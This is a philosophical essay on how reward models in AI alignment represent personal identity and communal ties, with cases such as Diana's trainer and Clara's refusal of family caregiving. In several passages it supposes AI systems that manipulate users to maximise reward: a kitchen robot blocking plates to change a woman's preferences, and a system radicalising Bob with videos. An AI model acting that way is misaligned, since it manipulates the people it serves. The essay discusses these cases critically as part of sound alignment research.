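But the critics must also assume that R* represents the person, and a function that is the same for everybody is poorly suited to that. Davis (2013), in *Identity*, makes an argument that counts against his fellow critics here. He says that two people with identical preferences are still two people, because each set of preferences belongs to a different person. So we can't use a person's "own" preferences to explain who she is without already knowing who she is. If even her particular utility function can't identify her, R* certainly can't. Without changing the mathematics, a modeller can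 treat R* as bookkeeping and the person as everything the state records about her, including her ties.

### Adding θ to the state doesn't choose the judge

The fourth step of the rewriting involved a choice about which θ to use. Putting an onion in the pot changes θ, and R* scored the onion by the θ she had before the change. It could have used the θ she had afterwards, or the one she started the day with.

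In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues ask whether putting θ in the state would make their own model unnecessary. They think the proposal could mean that the person's θ at each step evaluates that step, which is the real-time objective that favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Otherwise, it leaves open which θ evaluates what, and the original question remains.

In the kitchen, a robot that maximises a fixed reward has a reason to interfere with the woman whether outcomes are scored by her current θ or her starting θ. The choice determines whether it steers her towards onions or keeps her on plates. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a woman who loves onions can get up to 2 more points per soup than one who loves plates. If outcomes are scored by her current θ, the robot has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions. If they are scored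 by her starting θ, the robot has a reason to stop her when, while exploring the kitchen, she is about to pick up an onion and drop it in a pot on her way back. This would help the team, but one onion would move θ to ½, and she might then spend less time on plates.

The proof that rewriting is always possible doesn't help to choose between Bob's original θ, his final θ and his θ at each step, because it starts from a score already given to every sequence. The three options score the same videos differently, and the theorem can turn any of the three sets of scores into a fixed reward.

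Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one true reward function that already settles how much her earlier and later selves should count, and they doubt that anyone could learn it if it existed. We would have to correct her answers for every bias, or else ask her when she was in an ideal state to answer. They quote the philosopher Richard Brandt's description of an ideal observer as someone fully informed, imaginative, calm and "impartial". Impartiality would be a strange requirement here, because an impartial version of the woman from the strict community would care no more about her own mother than about anyone else's. We would be removing her ties before asking her what they were worth. We could more modestly ask what she would want if she were only better informed, but we would still have to decide which changes along the way count as learning.

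### Diana and her personal trainer

In another appendix, Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics of a DR-MDP may not determine the right answer even if there is one. Their example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. When she is energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she is tired and will resent it.

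Diana's case has the same structure as Bob's and the chess-playing child's. Yet many people will think that Diana is a better judge of her life when energetic, and that Bob is a worse judge of his when influenced. If both intuitions are right, no rule that considers only structure can get both cases right. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an AI placed at random in one of the two cases.

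They assume these verdicts only for the sake of argument. Elsewhere, they mark nudging Diana with a question mark and leaving her alone with a qualified tick, since she may have every right not to be bothered. The argument requires only that the case for nudging her be better than the case for showing Bob the videos.

An obvious response is to add the missing facts to the model. If the state recorded that Bob now believes falsehoods and that Diana is only short of sleep, the two cases would no longer have the same structure. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on this incompleteness, but expect that including everything relevant will be very hard in practice. The modeller must also decide what is relevant, since Bob's change and Diana's differ in countless ways, such as the hour of the day and the brand of phone. A modeller who includes false beliefs but not the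 brand of phone has already made a judgement about what makes a change good.

### Three tests

We therefore need to look at what a model represents as well as whether its reward is fixed. Three tests seem useful. They draw on what Sandel and Taylor said about persons, though neither philosopher proposed these tests or had reward functions in mind.

The reasons test checks whether a tie counts in the model as a reason that the person can weigh and reject, or only as a cause of what she wants. Suppose the value of the woman's membership drops from 15 to 10, while the move is still worth 12 to her. An assistant that tracks only these numbers will switch from helping her stay to helping her leave, whether the value dropped because she found out that the elders lied about why a friend left or because she has slept badly all week. The lie gives her a reason to leave, and she would have to reconsider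 if it turned out that the elders had told the truth. Poor sleep gives her a reason to rest rather than to leave. A model passes if it connects the tie to what she thinks supports it, so that the assistant can treat the two cases differently.

Without such connections, an assistant can't tell persuading her from manipulating her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want. Akerlof and Kranton's model has this weakness. Davis compares the self in it to a thermostat that keeps anxiety down, and contrasts it with the economist Amartya Sen's view that people can examine their own values and decide which of their social identities to embrace. Sen accused communitarians of leaving no room for this, because they said that people discover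 their identities rather than choose them. But Sandel allows that a person can reflect on her ties, and MacIntyre that she can rebel against them, so testing a theory by whether it leaves room for such reflection doesn't favour the liberals.

An extension passes the behaviour test if the tie would ever lead the robot to act differently than it would with a fixed θ and no record of the tie. If the robot would always act the same, the extra detail makes no difference to the person the robot serves, and the designer can fairly say that the simpler picture was only a model. State augmentation alone can't pass, because it preserves the optimal policies. Passing isn't always good, since the kitchen robot that blocks the plates passes easily.

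Finally, the survival test is whether the model can distinguish the changes a person survives as herself from those she doesn't. Someone who gives up a constitutive tie may not remain herself, and the size of the change in θ doesn't show whether she has. Her preference for paperclips could go from 0.2 to 0.8 without anyone noticing, but a much smaller change in θ that reflected a loss of faith could leave her unsure who she was. An assistant needs to tell these changes apart before it helps her do something she can't undo.

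Some recent work answers a related but different question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preference, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. This distinction would help with Bob, but it doesn't help a woman who is right to leave her community and still has to work out who she is afterwards.

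*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's point that some experiences transform a person's values, and warns that an assistant that holds people to their present values may prevent them from growing. It suggests letting the assistant update its picture of the user quickly. Such an assistant would follow the change in the woman's values after she left, but it would follow the change in Bob's just as well. The paper also cites Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person should decide by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and expected future selves, but we can take that average only if we already know which selves are hers.

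### How the extensions do

The table applies the tests to each extension in the form researchers have given it so far.

| Extension | Is the tie a reason she can weigh and reject? | Does the robot act differently? | Can it say which changes she survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent reward | No. Her role sets the weights | Yes. It helps her one way at work and another at home | No. A divided life is simply her θ |
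| Changing reward | No. θ moves by a transition rule | Yes, but how depends on which θ is the judge | No. Every change is a move from one θ to another |
| Self-learned reward | Partly. Results are evidence, but she can't question what they are evidence of | Yes. It lets her try things again | No. θ was there all along |
| Recursive reward | No. The weight she gives to others is a number | Yes, when the other person's wants change | No. What she wants for herself stays the same |
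| Norm-dependent reward | Partly. She can break a norm if the cost is low enough | Yes. It leaves the neighbour's apples alone | No. Her base reward stays the same |
| Several-human reward | No. The robot weighs people against one another | Yes. It compromises between them | No. Each person keeps a private reward |
| Thick models of value | Yes, by design | It should, but evidence is scarce | Partly. They may show whether she endorses a change |
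| Role norms | Only if the assistant also has a thick model of her | Yes. It helps her think before it acts | No. It leaves the question to her |

Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. An agent in the orchard does consider the rule against taking apples, but only as a penalty. It can't judge whether the rule is fair, or follow it because it protects a neighbour who has nothing else to eat.

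Thick models do best because they would include people's reasons. Edelman and colleagues say that such models should distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one that results from pressure or manipulation. They apply the same distinction to whole societies, arguing that in a model that contains only preferences, the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift rather than progress. But a person's endorsement of a change doesn't show that their identity survived it. Paul the Apostle, Rawls's example of a changed identity, surely endorsed his conversion.

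The other extensions mostly pass only the behaviour test, but that still matters to users. An office worker gets better help from an assistant that takes into account that she cares about her colleague, whether or not Sandel would accept the model.

### Whether any formal model could pass

A defender of reward functions could say that these tests are too strict, because no formal model could pass them. Anything a modeller writes down to represent a reason will be another variable that affects the others according to a rule, which makes it a cause. A full description of the woman's brain would fail too, and nobody would conclude that she never acts for reasons. Philosophers also disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, so it seems unfair to expect an answer from a planning model.

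This is wrong about the reasons test. A model passes if it treats a lie differently from a week of bad sleep, and a model that works by rules can do that. The state could record what the woman believes about her friend's departure and how this belief supports her loyalty. New evidence would then change the belief and, through it, the value of her membership, while tiredness would lower the value only until she had rested. By the theorem of Carroll and colleagues, a modeller could rewrite all of this with a fixed reward function without changing the best policies. So a model with a fixed reward can pass, and the models that fail do so because of what their states leave out.

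Models can pass to different degrees, though. The woman might decide that one lie is no reason to leave, and so reject the link between the belief and her loyalty. The modeller can make that link open to revision too, but then something else has to determine how she revises it. For Kymlicka, that would be her other ends, which she can examine in turn. A model with a finite list of standards can include many such examinations, but perhaps not every one she might think of.

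The defender has a better case against the survival test, although some formal work comes close to passing it. Davis describes a game-theoretic model by Michael Bacharach in which a person's social identities are separate selves that form a team and choose by asking what "we" should do. Such a model could treat the woman as a team of a daughter, a believer and a student, which would lose a member if she gave up her faith. This represents something about her identity that a change in θ doesn't. But the model would still need a rule for when a team that has lost a member is the same team, and people disagree about this even for football clubs.

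Davis suggests identifying a person by her place in a pattern of relationships, since that doesn't presuppose who she is. Unlike changing her brand of staples, leaving the community would then change what identifies her. The suggestion fits Sandel's view well and would be easy to represent as a network. But it has trouble with twins who have the same parents and friends, because they may have the same place in the pattern. It would also need a way to tell constitutive relationships from the rest. Otherwise, losing touch with forty acquaintances would count for more than losing a mother.

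The survival test is therefore too strict if it requires a model to say whether the woman would still be the same person after leaving. She may not know this herself, and an assistant that claimed to know would be presumptuous. It is more reasonable to require that the model can represent the question as open. Before a decision of this kind, the assistant would then not rely on her present θ or a forecast of her later one to settle the matter, and it would avoid steps she couldn't reverse. None of the reward models in the table does this, because each always uses some θ or base reward to evaluate the outcome. An assistant that followed the norms of a good assistant might do it, if it could recognise that she was facing such a decision.

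## Whether an assistant should give communal ties authority over the individual

Even if Sandel, Taylor and MacIntyre are right that a woman's family or church can be part of who she is, it doesn't follow that her assistant should serve her family against her wishes as a way of serving her. Taylor accepts the premise, and he explained why this doesn't follow.

### What people are and what to favour

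In "Cross-Purposes: The Liberal-Communitarian Debate" (1989), Taylor separates ontology from advocacy. The ontological question is whether we can explain a society and its goods entirely in terms of its individuals, as atomists believe and holists deny. The advocacy question is how much weight to give individual rights and freedom when they conflict with a community's goals. Answers range from individualism to collectivism. Sadian (2009), in *Arguing from Identity*, emphasises Taylor's point that someone with either ontology can take either side on advocacy, although critics tend to assume that every holist is a collectivist.

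Taylor gives an example of each combination. The table adds an assistant that would fit it.

| | Favours the individual | Favours the group |
|---|---|---|
| Atomist | Robert Nozick. The assistant treats a woman's ties as things she happens to value, and does what she asks | The psychologist B. F. Skinner's planned utopia. The assistant treats her as a separate bundle of habits, and trains her to fit the plan |
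| Holist | Wilhelm von Humboldt. The assistant assumes that her ties may be part of who she is, helps her think and talk about them, and leaves the decision to her | Karl Marx. The assistant assumes the same about her ties, and lets the group's shared goals outweigh her refusal |

Ontology still matters because it helps, in Taylor's words, to "define the options it is meaningful to support". For example, both assistants that favour the individual would help a woman leave home. The atomist one might stop once it had found her a flat. The holist one would also look for people she could talk to, since it assumes that she can't work out alone who she is.

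Taylor thinks that a liberal state may have to support particular ways of life when they are in decline. Sadian uses Taylor's own distinction to argue that his account of identity isn't enough to establish this. A designer could make a similar mistake. A woman's dialect may be part of who she is, but that wouldn't justify an assistant that kept answering her in dialect because too few young people speak it, after she had asked for the national language.

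Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, draws a much stronger conclusion from Taylor's ontology. He agrees that Taylor doesn't regard groups as persons, but he thinks that if a culture's goods can't be divided among its members, the only adequate response is full autonomy for the community that forms their identities. This conclusion seems hasty. Taylor compares a culture to a language, without which no individual sentence would mean anything. Anyone who values being able to speak therefore has a reason to value the language, even if she disagrees with most of what people say in it.

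### Communities that hold on to their members

Amy Gutmann argued in "Communitarian Critics of Liberalism" (1985) that communitarians had overlooked what settled communities do to people who don't fit in. Sandel had suggested that intolerance flourishes where people have lost their roots. Gutmann replied that much of it has come from people with deep roots who were sure that repression served a higher cause. The Puritans of Salem, for example, hunted witches because their common good required it. She complained that the communitarians want us to live in Salem without believing in witches. She thought their ideas could supplement liberal rights but not replace them.

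The communitarian sociologist Amitai Etzioni points out that a community can support its values by moral appeal, without asking the state to enforce them. But he recognises that a place like Salem can compel its members morally even when the state doesn't, and he notes that Sandel never describes the institutions that would sustain the community he has in mind. An assistant could easily become one of those institutions. A village that now relies on gossip to learn which of its daughters are applying for jobs elsewhere would find out the same evening if their assistants answered to the village.

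Marilyn Friedman's objection in "Feminism and Modern Friendship" (1989) is harder for communitarians to answer, because she accepts that relationships make people who they are. She objects to their choice of examples, which are mostly families, neighbourhoods and nations. People find themselves in these communities without choosing them, and many have expected women to serve everyone else. Friedman thinks communitarians move too easily from saying that a community formed someone to saying that its demands on her are legitimate. She suggests friendship and the voluntary groups found in cities as better models.

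Taylor can accept most of this. Cohen quotes a passage from *Sources of the Self* in which Taylor says a person can stop defining herself by the community she was born into and turn to people who share her idea of the good. She still depends on other people to make sense of her life, but they are different people. A communitarian might worry that chosen friends will tell her only what she wants to hear, because she could drop them if they didn't. That is a risk, but parents who will stop speaking to her if she disagrees aren't reliable critics either.

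### Whether refusing requires an independent self

Cohen argues that communitarians can't explain how anyone refuses her community's demands. MacIntyre says that people are co-authors of their lives. Suppose a woman breaks with what her family expects. Either the family's story determined even that choice, and she wasn't free, or part of her is independent of her community. Cohen also uses one of MacIntyre's own examples, a priest who performs his duties but no longer believes what his church teaches. Cohen concludes that someone who can be at odds with his role is not identical to it.

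Cohen regards this argument as less conclusive than his argument that communitarians contradict themselves about modern society. Communitarians might mean only that nobody can be a person outside every community, which would leave people free to do as they like within one. He finds that claim implausible because we can imagine someone leaving society precisely to avoid becoming an automaton, and we wouldn't say she had stopped being a person.

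We may not have to choose between determinism and independence. A woman who grew up speaking English can say something that nobody has said before. She needs the language to say it, but the language doesn't determine what she says. MacIntyre's co-authors need only this much freedom. If Cohen wants to call it independence, communitarians can accept the word without giving up much, and both sides would then agree that she can refuse her community's demands.

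Cohen also repeats a warning from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If all people have a deep self that wants community, whatever they say they want, then others can claim to know what a person really wants, and that person is in no position to contradict them. An assistant built on this idea could treat every complaint a woman made about her family as superficial.

### A daughter who refuses

In Clara's family, one daughter in each generation stays at home to look after the parents. Clara is 27 and it is her turn. She asks her assistant to help her write to her parents to say she won't do it.

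If the assistant assumes, as in CIRL, that she knows her fixed θ and is trying to communicate it, then it writes the letter because she asked for it. But many systems that learn from people allow for mistakes. The most common way to do this, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise, is Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that the probability that a person makes a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably she picks the better option.

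Suppose β = 1 and the assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses about Clara. Either doing what her family expects is worth 1 more to her than refusing, or it is worth 1 less. Each time she complies, the odds of the first hypothesis rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and each time she refuses, they fall by the same factor. Clara has complied five times and now refuses for the first time, so the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The assistant is therefore 98% sure that she wants to do what her family expects, and it treats her refusal as a mistake.

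Now suppose the assistant also knows that the family stops speaking to anyone who refuses, and that this lowers Clara's reward by 2 on either hypothesis. Complying is then worth 3 or 1 more to her than refusing, depending on the hypothesis, so she would usually comply either way. Her five past choices are therefore only weak evidence of what she wants, while her one refusal is strong evidence. The probability that she really wants the role falls to about 40%.

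Knowing about the norm therefore helps the assistant understand her. Including the norm in the reward it maximises for her, which makes that reward norm-dependent, has a very different effect. Suppose that, apart from the norm, refusing is worth 6 more to Clara than accepting. The assistant is 90% sure that the norm is in force, and breaking it would make her 10 worse off. Refusing is then worth 3 less than accepting (6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3), so the assistant advises her to accept. If breaking the norm made her only 5 worse off, refusing would be worth 1.5 more than accepting, and the assistant would help her write the letter. So the more harshly the family punishes refusal, the more likely the assistant is to support the family.

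The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard made this calculation for themselves. Clara has made it too, since she knows how her family behaves and has asked for the letter anyway. A friend might still mention the downside, but would then try to reduce it, perhaps by suggesting that Clara talk to a sympathetic aunt first.

If many families had assistants like this, the norm could also sustain itself, as the useless norms in the orchard did. If Clara's assistant talks her into complying, her cousin's assistant will have more evidence that daughters in this family stay at home.

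A good assistant would write the letter, because the decision is Clara's. It would also consider her parents, who will need care from somebody. It might ask whether she wants to offer something else, such as two weekends a month or part of the cost of a carer, and leave the offer out if she says no.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in East Asian societies influenced by Confucianism widely believe, as Clara's parents do, that children have a profound duty to care for elderly parents. Mainland China, Japan and Singapore have laws that require children to support their parents financially, while Korea and Hong Kong rely more on tax breaks and housing benefits that make it easier to care for them at home. An assistant should tell Clara about any law that applies to her. Otherwise it can follow Korea and Hong Kong in making the duty easier to fulfil without enforcing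 it, for example by looking for a flat near her parents or finding out what day care costs. The duty in these societies also falls on children generally, while Clara's family assigns it to one daughter, so her parents could be right that the duty exists but wrong about who has to carry it out.

Clara's parents might also disagree about what makes an assistant good. They would have a say in the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, and they may sincerely think a good assistant would encourage a daughter to come home. Taylor's proposal for human rights could help here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people from different traditions would agree on norms while still disagreeing about why they are right. Clara's parents may think she owes them an honest answer, and a liberal may think she has a right to give any answer she likes, but both could accept that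 the assistant must not write to her parents behind her back. The encyclopedia warns that such agreements may be too general to settle real disputes. Everyone might agree that the assistant must not manipulate Clara but disagree about whether reminding her of her grandmother's sacrifices would count as manipulation.

### A daughter who accepts

Suppose instead that Clara is happy to stay at home. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that we can't always take such contentment at face value, because people with few options may learn to want only what they can get. Philosophers call these learned wants adaptive preferences. Sen cites a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived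 group. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with a violent husband for years. She thought the abuse was bad, but that women have to put up with such things.

Correcting for the family's punishments helps if Clara wants to refuse but is afraid to. It doesn't help if her wants have adapted so that she no longer wants to refuse. An assistant that learned her θ perfectly would then help her to live contentedly with very little. This is part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' worry about social norms that shape people's preferences in oppressive ways. They add that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so a designer can't get the answer from it.

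It would be just as bad to assume that every contented daughter has been oppressed. Many people care for their parents willingly and for good reasons. An assistant that ignored Clara's "yes" on that assumption would do what Berlin feared, this time in the name of a deep self that wants to leave. Nussbaum answers that governments should secure people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, and let them decide which to use. Liberals can accept this without denying that society forms people. Keba points out that Joseph Raz, a liberal philosopher, makes an adequate range of options a condition of autonomy.

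This suggests that an assistant should find out whether Clara knows that she could refuse, and what her life would be like if she did. If she has never spoken to a woman who refused, it could offer to find one. If she still wants to stay, it should help her do that well, for example by checking whether she can claim any money as a carer. It doesn't have to decide whether her preference is adaptive, and it probably couldn't do so reliably.

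### Argument within a tradition

Matravers and Pike argue that if moral norms come from existing communities, as communitarians hold, it is hard to say what is wrong with a community whose norms are bad. The philosopher Michael Walzer, another critic of Rawls, suggested that the Indian caste system might be just by its own standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his suggestion inspired few readers, and many Indian thinkers regard caste as something their country should overcome.

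MacIntyre has a better answer. In *After Virtue*, he describes a living tradition as an argument that people carry on over generations, partly about which goods the tradition exists to pursue. When they only try to preserve what they have inherited, the tradition is dying or already dead. Clara might write that her family has always believed in looking after one another, and that leaving the work to one daughter is a poor way of doing it. She would be criticising her family by its own standards, and her parents could use the same standards to reply. An assistant that talked her into obeying would prevent the kind of argument that keeps the tradition alive.

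This answer works only if daughters can take part in the argument. If only fathers and sons have a say, the family can argue for generations without discussing who does the caring. Clara's parents also have little reason to listen to her objections if she will have to comply anyway. So a communitarian who agrees with MacIntyre has a reason to let Clara decide what her assistant does for her, and that reason doesn't assume she existed before her ties. If her parents ask the assistant to change her mind, it can offer to pass on their arguments, tell her whose they are, and let her reply.
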